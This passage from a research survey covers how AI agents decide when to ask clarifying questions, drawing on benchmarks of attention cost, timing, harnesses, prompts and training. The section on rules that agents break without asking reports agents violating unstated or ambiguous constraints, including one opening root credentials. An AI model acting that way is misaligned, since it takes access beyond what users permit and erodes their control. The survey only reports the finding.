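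How often Sonnet asked questions depended on how much it needed the missing detail, as well as on the user. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the detail was essential and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was easy to infer and the executive was busy.

### What a question takes from the user

Gain per question treats all questions alike, unlike the attention measure of Zhang and colleagues. For a conversation with a set Q of optional questions, their formula for the attention used is

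A = Σ_{q∈Q} [1 + (1 − r(q)/20) + (1 − v(q)/10)]

Here r is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer should be, from 0 to 10. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigns both scores based on the conversation up to the question, without the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if the answer turns out to be useless. A question scores high on value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. A clear question with r = 16 and v = 8 uses 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the user has already answered it, v drops to 0 and the same question uses 2.2 units.

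Two annotators compared 80 pairs of questions for each score. The judge agreed with them 90% of the time on both scores, about as often as they agreed with each other. Grok-4.6, a judge from another developer, agreed with them only 77% of the time on the value score, so the scores depend on which model assigns them.

The researchers also had two other annotators read 120 pairs of complete conversations to check whether the measure matches what people find tiring. When one conversation in a pair had more questions, the annotators judged its questions more burdensome 91% of the time, but the whole conversation more tiring only 63% of the time. When both had the same number of questions, the value score alone predicted the more tiring conversation in 74% of judgments, almost as well as the full measure. Ease of reading and question length each predicted it in 57%, hardly better than chance,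 so pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones.

That conclusion needs some caution, because the pairs differed much more in value than in ease of reading, which made them a weak test of the reading score. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, and someone who has to stop work to answer a long question might feel differently about it.

#### Limiting the number of questions

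Zhang and colleagues used the measure to compare eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on an online shopping task. The simulated users revealed details only when asked. Without any questions the agents scored an average of 35.4 out of 100, and with as many as they liked they scored 49.4. The researchers then set limits of one, two or three questions per conversation:

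| Limit | Attention saved | Score lost | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Agents with a limit kept 86% to 94% of the total score, but much of that score required no questions, so the last column is the fairer measure.

Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the usual gain. A user who would give up more than two points to avoid one unit of attention is therefore better off with a limit on questions. Telling agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of users' attention.

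"One question" here means one message, which contained about two separate questions on average. On the shopping task, an agent could ask for size, color and price at once, and agents limited to one message kept 93% of the gain. In the three customer service settings, where the right question often depends on an earlier answer, agents with the same limit kept only 20% to 35%.

A tight limit on questions does the most harm to a model that asks good ones. On telecom support, GPT-6-Astra scored 65 with one question, 78 with two and 84 with three. When each unit of attention was counted as equal to three points, the three models that gained the most per unit did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. On a separate research task with up to 20 hidden clues, limits reduced the attention used by only 16% and lowered scores by 3.1 points, so the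 loss outweighed the savings under the same weighting.

#### Remembering earlier answers

An agent with a limit on questions still has to choose which ones to drop. The review procedure in the same study checks each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, then approves, rewrites or blocks it.

Under the same limits, this procedure saved a further 13% of attention and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Compared with a plain limit that used the same amount of attention, it produced questions that the judge rated more valuable, but the scores did not detectably differ.

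The record was essential to the review, which removed good and bad questions alike when it covered only recent parts of the conversation. This hurt GPT-6-Astra on telecom support, where a limit of one question made each mistake more harmful. The average value of its questions fell from 7.8 without any review to 3.6 with a review that had no record. The agent kept asking which phone line the customer meant, often after the customer had given the number. Such repeats fell from 36% to 1% when the agent had the full record. Even the best model in the study wasted questions because it could no longer see the answers, a problem that had little to do with its judgment.

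On the shopping task, the record caused a different mistake. When a product page listed sizes, the reviewing model treated the size as known, though the page didn't show which one the shopper wanted. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked were about requirements the shopper actually had. With the number of questions held equal, agents with the review uncovered 2.9 percentage points fewer of the shopper's requirements than agents with only a limit. A filter can therefore make the remaining questions look better while the agent learns less. The researchers then required a reason for every block, such as a quotation of the user's earlier answer. With three GPT models, this raised the shopping score from 40.0 to 45.2.

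### Questions that would change the plan

A judge model can only estimate whether a question is worth asking, but for some tasks a computer can calculate it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling flights. The agent receives a request and some records, and a simulated user knows facts that the records lack. An optimization program finds the best plan with and without each fact.

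In one task, two vehicles take people to appointments. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to return by 11:40, but today it has to return by 10:00. Vehicle 2 also has to return earlier than recorded. Only the change to vehicle 1 affects the best plan, although both changes sound equally important. An agent that understands the task should ask about vehicle 1 first.

The value of knowing a fact h is its regret:

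Δ_h = min_x max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}

Here x is a plan and ℓ is its loss, which is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The agent doesn't know whether h holds, so it looks for the plan with the smallest loss in the worse of the two cases. If the same plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret is zero. For vehicle 1 the regret is 0.353, meaning that even the safest plan could turn out 35% longer than the best one.

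That figure applies to an agent that knows only the records. If the agent knows all the other facts, the regret for vehicle 1 falls to 0.007. The same task has an unwritten rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. The regret for this rule is zero when the agent knows only the records, but rises to 0.141 when it knows everything else. The best question can therefore depend on the answers to other questions, so an agent that ranks its questions once, at the start, may rank them wrongly.

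To test whether models go after the facts that matter, Tang and colleagues paired many of them with irrelevant twins, like the return time of vehicle 2. The table shows what the agents had learned before they submitted their first plan, and the loss of that plan:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts uncovered | Irrelevant twins uncovered | Loss of first plan | Loss when given all facts |
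|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones. All three targeted their questions poorly, and with one run per task, differences of 5 to 11 points are too small to rank them on this. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, but when it had to ask for facts, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out.

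Skill at planning did not predict skill at asking questions. GLM-5.3 Flash made better plans than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when both had all the facts, but it almost never asked for missing facts.

On the 17 largest tasks that the optimization program could solve exactly, the small preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones. When a task involves many flights or clients, a model has to solve much of the problem before it can tell which ones to ask about. On the easiest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 3.3 questions per task, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.18.

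The simulated user answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asks "Are there any other constraints?" gets no information, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the van that has to be back by ten. The rule stops agents from collecting every fact with one question, but it also penalizes what would often be the most efficient question to ask a person.

#### How real people answer

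Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions on 22 of these tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants had notes with the hidden facts and could see whether a proposed plan would work. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact in 7% of such replies. People also wrote shorter messages, averaging 24 characters compared with 35 for the simulated user.

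A test whose simulated user readily volunteers information makes guessing first and learning from the correction look easier than it is. Real people may say only that the plan is wrong, and the agent then has to ask anyway. This weakens the argument that an agent should guess whenever the user can fix a mistake, because that argument assumes the user will give a useful correction.

The damage was small in these sessions. After up to two revisions, 7.6% of the agent's plans were still impossible to carry out when it worked with people, compared with 6.1% when it worked with the simulated user. Its first plans were better with people, when 33% were impossible, than with the simulated user, when 48% were. Simulated users can evidently be harder to work with in one part of a conversation and easier in another.

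The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. The results in the table come from tests with this version. But the participants were playing a role from notes, and a dispatcher sending out real vans might volunteer more information or have less patience.

### Newer models against older ones

The customer service study is the best available comparison between model generations, because all eight models worked with the same tools and simulated users. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each model gained from being allowed to ask unlimited questions and how much attention it used. The last column divides the gain by the attention.

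| Model | Score without asking | Gain from asking | Attention used | Points per unit of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.5 | 23.0 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 29.7 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 14.6 | 4.49 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 12.8 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 4.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 14.5 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 |
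| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 2.5 | 3.31 | 0.8 |

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-6-Astra, the attention used fell at each step and the gain rose. Grok-4.6 used about half as much attention as Grok-4.3 and gained twice as much. These results are consistent with asking fewer and better-targeted questions. The judge was somewhat biased toward OpenAI's models when scoring ease of reading, but the bias is too small to explain these improvements and doesn't affect the two Grok models.

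The averages hide a lot of variation between tasks. Each cell below lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6-Astra, in that order:

| Task | Gain from asking | Attention used | Judged value of the questions (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 19 / 14 / 15 | 7.4 / 5.7 / 3.4 | 5.8 / 6.7 / 8.9 |
| Airline | 4 / 11 / 18 | 8.7 / 5.5 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 6.6 / 8.2 |
| Telecom | 6 / 6 / 32 | 8.6 / 3.6 / 2.4 | 6.7 / 6.4 / 7.3 |
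| Online shopping | 16 / 21 / 27 | 2.1 / 2.4 / 2.2 | 7.2 / 6.4 / 6.4 |

Improvement was clearest in the airline results, where each generation took up less of the user's attention, asked better questions and gained more from asking. In shop customer service, GPT-6-Astra gained less from asking than GPT-4.1 but took up less than half as much attention. On the online shopping task, the newer models took up about as much attention as GPT-4.1, and the judge rated their questions lower, yet they gained more. This may be because they were better at using the answers to find the right product.

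Telecom has the sharpest contrast, but GPT-6-Astra's 1.6 questions per conversation there include only optional ones. It also sent about 11.7 requests per conversation that the telecom task required, so the customer had much more to do than answer one or two questions. Across all models and tasks, agents with no limit sent more of these required requests (3.4 per conversation) than optional questions (2.8).

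The Llama models are an exception to the pattern between generations. Llama-4-Maverick used more attention than the older Llama-3.3-70B, and its gain from asking was too small to distinguish from zero. It also scored lower without asking questions, so the newer model was not more capable at these tasks.

General skill does not reliably predict how well a model asks, even within this study. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score without asking but ranked sixth in efficiency, measured as points per unit of attention. GPT-OSS-120B ranked sixth without asking but third in efficiency, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. Grok-4.6 scored lower than Grok-4.3 when neither could ask, but far higher when both could. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between score without asking and efficiency is about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

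This mismatch could arise partly because a model that already succeeds without asking has less to gain from asking. But GPT-6-Astra had the highest score without asking and was still the most efficient. A more likely reason is that developers trained these models differently.

Whether a better model asks fewer questions also depends on what the older models did wrong. In customer service, many of GPT-4.1's questions were unnecessary, so a better model could ask fewer without losing anything. On the coding and database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, the older models had missed most of the gaps, and GPT-5.5 improved by asking more. In Ask2Decide, the best planner asked the most questions and still missed about half of the facts that mattered. To do well on those tasks, a model would probably have to replace its irrelevant questions with relevant ones, and might have to ask more in total.

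## How timing, instructions and software change asking

A question that would help at the start of a task can be useless near the end. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. A question at the second step would have saved that work. But an agent that asks before looking at the files may ask about facts they contain. It will also miss gaps that appear only during the work, as most of the gaps in the test by Trinh and colleagues do.

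### What an answer is worth at different moments

To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers switched off the agents' question tool and supplied the missing detail themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They used 84 of the incomplete tasks made by Pu and colleagues. The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the same model usually needed with the full description. The missing detail was a goal (what to deliver), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context.

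The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts:

| Missing detail | Full description | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Context | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
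| **Software repairs** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Context | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

On tool use, learning the goal at the 10% mark added 38 points, while learning it at 30% added only 10. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but did not name a format, and all three models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. Agents that learned early that the user wanted CSV produced it from the start. When they learned this at the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and when they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

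The researchers conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task, because an agent can often find the right data by exploring. The evidence for this is weak, since the gain from such an answer fell from 13 points at 10% of the way through to 3 points at 30%, proportionally as steep a fall as for answers about goals. The context results on tool use come from only five combinations of task and model, too few to interpret.

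The study explains the decline with an upper limit on the value of a late answer:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing detail. If an answer was worth 10 at the start and 60% of the actions so far depend on that detail, the answer is now worth at most 4. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so an answer about the goal should lose value quickly.

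The limit assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, but on software repairs it apparently could. An answer about the goal still raised success by 25 points when it came at the 90% mark, compared with 40 points at 10%. Code is easy to rewrite, and agents could keep working after the 90% mark. The shortest software tasks needed only one action, so all five messages came at the same moment in those tasks. On software repairs, every kind of answer at 70% and 90% beat having none, which contradicts the warning in the study's abstract that an answer after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than no answer.

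Late answers waste work even when the agent recovers. When the answer came at the 10% mark in tool-use tasks, 38% of the agent's earlier actions were ones it did not take when it had the full description. This share rose to 53% when the answer came at the 90% mark. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so the true waste is smaller.

The researchers also argue that the best time to ask depends more on the task than on the model, because the models' results rose and fell together across tasks. But this would also happen if some tasks were harder for every model. A stronger model might still recover better from a late answer.

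In a separate experiment, three models could choose whether and when to ask questions during 300 sessions of office work. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, but Gemini 3 Flash never did. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%. The study calls this too late to ask about goals, but its evidence comes mainly from tool use. On the office tasks, agents that learned the goal did no better than agents that never did, no matter when they learned it. These tasks were so hard that agents succeeded only 20% of the time even with a full description of the goal.

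### Guessing, searching and asking

When an agent looks for information in several steps, a wrong guess can stay hidden. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require a chain of searches and contain one to three ambiguities. One is about a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", which could be *My Time at Portia* or *My Time at Sandrock*. The agent must then find the game's predecessor, that predecessor's publisher, and another title from the same publisher. If it picks the wrong game, it can still find a real publisher and continue with no sign of the mistake. If it asks, the simulated user says which award the game won.

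Tao and colleagues compared nine models on the 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached:

| What the agent did | Average share of steps | Average success at the step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |
| Asked before searching | 1% | Too few to measure |

Most of the ambiguous steps in the published examples have two or three candidates, so agents that guessed may have done little better than picking at random. Errors also compound when a question has several ambiguities. An agent that guesses each of three correctly 55% of the time gets all three right only 17% of the time. At 93% accuracy on each, it would get all three right 80% of the time.

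The researchers see the extra searching as a failure to ask when unsure. An agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, and reading more pages about them can't reveal which one the user meant. But agents probably also search more when a step is hard, which could explain why the long searches ended slightly worse than the short ones. The advantage of asking is much larger than this difference, though the simulated user helped by always giving a clue that resolved the ambiguity.

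Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked at 55% of these steps, Claude Opus 4.7 at 31%, and Tencent's Hunyuan 3.0 at 23%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the only model the researchers tested at two reasoning settings, recognized 37% of the ambiguous steps with medium reasoning and 47% with high reasoning. This improvement differs from several earlier results on reasoning, perhaps because a search gives the model rival candidates to reason about.

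### The same model in different software

Huang and colleagues tested how much the harness matters. They took 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report, and made seven versions of each. One was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, which gives the total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the ask rate over the six incomplete versions:

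| Model | Codex | NanoBot | OpenClaw | NullClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 47.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 19.4% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 5.9% | 32.1% | 15.0% |
| Average | 10.7% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 26.6% | |

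DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3% of its runs in OpenClaw and 47% in NullClaw. Average ask rates varied more across the four harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) than across the five models (3.9 points). Almost all of the difference between harnesses came from NullClaw. Without it, the standard deviation was 0.9 points for harnesses and 2.7 for models, so the choice among the other three harnesses mattered less on average than the choice of model.

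The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw made DeepSeek V4 Pro ask far more often and GPT-5.6 Sol ask about half as often, so researchers can't correct for the harness by subtracting the same amount for every model.

In the GPT pair, the more capable model, Sol, had an average ask rate nearly twice that of the cheaper Luna. Sol's rate was higher in all four harnesses, though only barely in NullClaw. In the DeepSeek pair, the larger model, Pro, had a higher average than Flash, but only because of NullClaw. In the other three harnesses, Flash averaged 10.3% and Pro 8.4%.

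Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate what the answers would have been worth:

Estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification during the run and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent asked and then stopped, but succeeded in two of its three attempts at the complete task, the failed run counts as 0.67 of a success.

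By this estimate, answers would have raised Sol's success by 9.5 points and Luna's by 4.8. Sol's larger gain came almost entirely from asking more often, since the average gain per run with a question was about the same for both. The DeepSeek models would each have gained about 11 points, but Pro asked in more runs, so it gained less per run with a question, possibly because it was slow. On the incomplete tasks, Pro exceeded the five-minute time limit in 17.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Flash.

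The estimate assumes that the user restores all the missing details and that the agent then works as if it had known them from the start. A question at the last step therefore counts as much as one at the first, but the timing experiments contradict this for tool use. The estimate also does not penalize the agent for rules it broke before asking.

### Rules that agents break without asking

The type of information missing from a request affected asking as much as the harness did. The table shows averages over all models and harnesses. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows the rules in the complete request, including any left out of the version it received.

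| Version of the task | Asked | Completed | Followed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
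| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal and so couldn't finish, but they could finish without knowing a rule. With constraints missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full description (77.5% against 77.0%), and every completed run broke a rule. In one such task, creating a storage bucket, GLM-5.3 in Codex opened an account profile and a file of root credentials in all three runs. It opened neither when the request included the rule.

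The wording of the requests partly explains the zero success rate. In a scheduling task, the version without the rule told agents to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", including the material that the full version put off limits, so an agent that opened it was following the user's instructions. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still warned agents away from clearly secret material, although the tool descriptions made the forbidden files sound relevant. In the ambiguous version, agents broke the rules in over half of runs and asked in fewer than 6%.

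This is a serious weakness if questions are meant to keep people in control, because a question about a constraint is often a request for permission. The estimated gains were small because agents asked about missing constraints so rarely that their questions covered only 4% of the failures that full information could have prevented. When they did ask, the estimated chance of turning the failure into a success was 65%.

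### Instructions to ask and instructions to act

A short instruction can change the ask rate as much as switching models. Tao and colleagues ran their search agents with a neutral prompt and with one that mentioned possible ambiguity and told the agent to ask when necessary. Across ten models, the second prompt nearly doubled the average number of questions per task, from 0.55 to 1.05. With both prompts, about 90% of the questions addressed the real ambiguity, so the models could evidently have asked more useful questions under the neutral prompt. However, every task contained an ambiguity, so the test gave agents little chance to ask needlessly.

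Asking more questions did not always improve accuracy. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions and its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. Gemini reached 81% when the questions it had to answer were unambiguous.

Commercial coding agents come with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. In February 2026, nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* compared the system prompts of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Codex prompt for general-purpose models told the model to keep going until the task was done and to solve problems itself before returning to the user. The Claude Code prompt had a section on asking questions during the work, which directed the model to use a tool called AskUserQuestion to collect preferences, clarify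 instructions and get decisions. nilenso reports that Claude Code behaved differently when given Codex's prompt, but gives no measurements.

OpenAI's published prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex is just as direct: "do not end on clarifications unless truly blocked." A change to Codex's code from the same February, preserved in a modified copy called *Agent IDE*, disabled the tool for asking questions in the default mode and instructed the model to work from assumptions. A low rate of questions through the tool in that mode would therefore have reflected the software, regardless of how inclined the model was to ask.

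According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and it may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide offers developers prompts that partly counteract this. One tells the model to finish all the work it is already authorized to do before asking, so that the user approves a concrete result. This reduces the number of questions but also delays them, so any misunderstanding of the goal will already have shaped the work.

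OpenAI's guide for its current models, *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests that the model stop for clarification only if the scope changes significantly, it is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. Otherwise, the model should make reversible assumptions and state them. This is close to the value-of-information rule, under which a question is worth less when the user can easily correct a mistake. The guide's approach depends on the model recognizing which decisions belong to the user, which the agents in Huang and colleagues' study rarely did when a constraint was unclear.

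Software also determines whether an agent has to stop working when it asks a question. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes Claude Code's tool for asking questions, which shows them in a dialog and makes the agent wait. GPT-6.2 can ask a question and continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, if the developer provides a tool for this. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes such a system in the command-line version of Codex, where new questions appear with a countdown timer. An agent that can keep working has less reason to put off a question, though answering still takes the user's attention.

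Other settings can prevent questions altogether. Anthropic tells developers who give Claude a custom list of tools that Claude can't use AskUserQuestion unless they include it. OpenClaw gives its question tool to the main agent but not to the helpers that agent starts. When nilenso examined Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, the model was instructed to use its best judgment and avoid asking if no user was present. If a user was present, it was to confirm before going clearly beyond the request.

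### How to interpret an ask rate

A model's ask rate depends on its instructions, its harness and the tasks it is given. Huang and colleagues ran Codex in its non-interactive mode with approvals switched off, so the 10.7% ask rate they measured is weak evidence of how often Codex asks when a user is present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less when Pu and colleagues described the user as a busy executive.

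Differences between models are more informative when they persist across several settings. Sol asked more often than Luna in every harness, which suggests a real difference between the two models. The order of the DeepSeek models depended on the harness, so their averages don't establish which is more inclined to ask. In the search tests, Doubao and Gemini asked the most with both prompts, and Hunyuan and Qwen3.6-Max asked the least. The six models ranked between these pairs changed order when the prompt changed, so small gaps in ask rate are weak evidence of a real difference.

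A change in settings can also hide a difference between model generations or be mistaken for one. Suppose a developer replaces GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra and adds the prompt OpenAI recommends for more independent work. Users may get fewer questions than before, even though the new model would have asked more under the old instructions.

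## How training discourages or teaches asking

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in two main ways, both of which can teach it to guess instead of asking. In preference training, raters compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model earns a reward when a program or a judge finds that it did the task.

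### Raters who see only one reply

Raters who compare single replies see a complete answer next to a clarifying question that hasn't yet helped the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters therefore favor complete answers that presume too much. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini were given a question about "football", and both assumed one meaning of the word without asking.

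Majority votes can make this worse. Suppose three of five raters have American football in mind, and the model guesses that. The majority will prefer the guess to a clarifying question, even though the guess gives the other two raters a wrong answer and a question could have served all five.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect in real conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. Each time that person spoke, a model wrote an alternative message from the same conversation history. The researchers counted requests to clarify something the other person had said, follow-up questions, and acknowledgments such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these.

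They also compared two versions of Mistral, an open model. One had learned from example conversations, and the other had gone through preference training. The table shows the percentage of messages of each type in the emotional-support conversations:

| Who wrote the messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Requests to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral, example conversations | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
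| Mistral, preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to do better | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens these habits. In this comparison, however, Mistral mostly replaced questions with acknowledgments, and the small drop in follow-up questions could be due to chance. Requests to clarify were too rare to show a trend. It is plausible that raters' preferences suppress clarifying questions, but these figures are only weak evidence for this.

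### Task rewards and lucky guesses

A lucky guess earns the same task reward as an informed success. Trinh and colleagues also point out that most tests of agents supply complete instructions. Asking a question can't raise the score when the instructions are complete, so training on such tasks gives a model no incentive to learn to ask.

A pass-or-fail reward can favor asking over guessing. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and the model always succeeds if it knows the right one. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.5, and asking earns 1 if someone answers. Asking loses this advantage if nobody replies during training, if a question uses up a step the agent needs, or if the guess is nearly always right.

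Some training methods also teach the model to repeat lucky guesses. In one common method, the model attempts each task many times and then trains on the attempts with the highest reward. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the example of a user who asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If the user meant the men's team, an attempt that assumes this gets the full reward, and the model learns to repeat the assumption. Berant and colleagues avoid this by averaging the reward of each strategy, such as answering at once or asking first, over all readings of the question. Assuming the men's team then succeeds for only one of the two readings, so asking can earn a higher reward.

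Training a model with users who answer its questions may not be enough to teach it to ask. *CLEAT* trained Qwen3-4B with simulated users and rewarded only the results. On requests with missing information, the model resolved every gap in 24% of cases, the same share as before training.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Zhang, Knox and Choi score a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. For each query, a model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users who want different answers reply to each question, and the model then answers each user. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted, and they score the direct answer the same way. The direct answer wins ties, so the model learns not to ask when a question wouldn't help more users get the answer they want.

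The researchers tested this on AmbigQA with three small models. They compared it with a reward model, a program that predicts raters' preferences, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and measure how well the final answers match what the users wanted:

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, learned from examples | Asks, trained with the reward model | Asks, trained on final answers |
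|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by the final answers they led to scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than judging them with the reward model. Preferences between single replies evidently predict poorly which questions are useful. But the reward model ranked only questions, so the result doesn't show whether raters prefer answers over questions.

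Asking also helped on questions that have only one answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. The gain may also have come from hints, because the simulated users knew the target answer. A filter removed replies that contained the answer, but it would have missed less direct hints.

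The models in the table either always asked or never did. When the researchers trained versions that could choose, the three models asked clarifying questions about 56% to 61% of the queries. The training had taught Llama 2 a lot about what to ask but very little about when to ask. Its choices agreed 53.7% of the time with human labels of which queries were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same ask rate.

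Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a reply m is the expected score of the whole conversation that follows from it:

MR(m) = E_f [R*(h, m, f | g)]

Here h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation, g is what the user wants, and R* is the score of the complete conversation. The average is estimated from several continuations with a simulated user, each with a limited number of turns. R* combines the quality of the result with a judge model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user, minus a penalty for length. Asking whether an article's conclusion should keep the tone of its introduction therefore earns a reward if the finished article turns out better, even though the question itself adds no text to the article.

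Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the untrained model and with a version that a prompt encouraged to ask questions:

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: average pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
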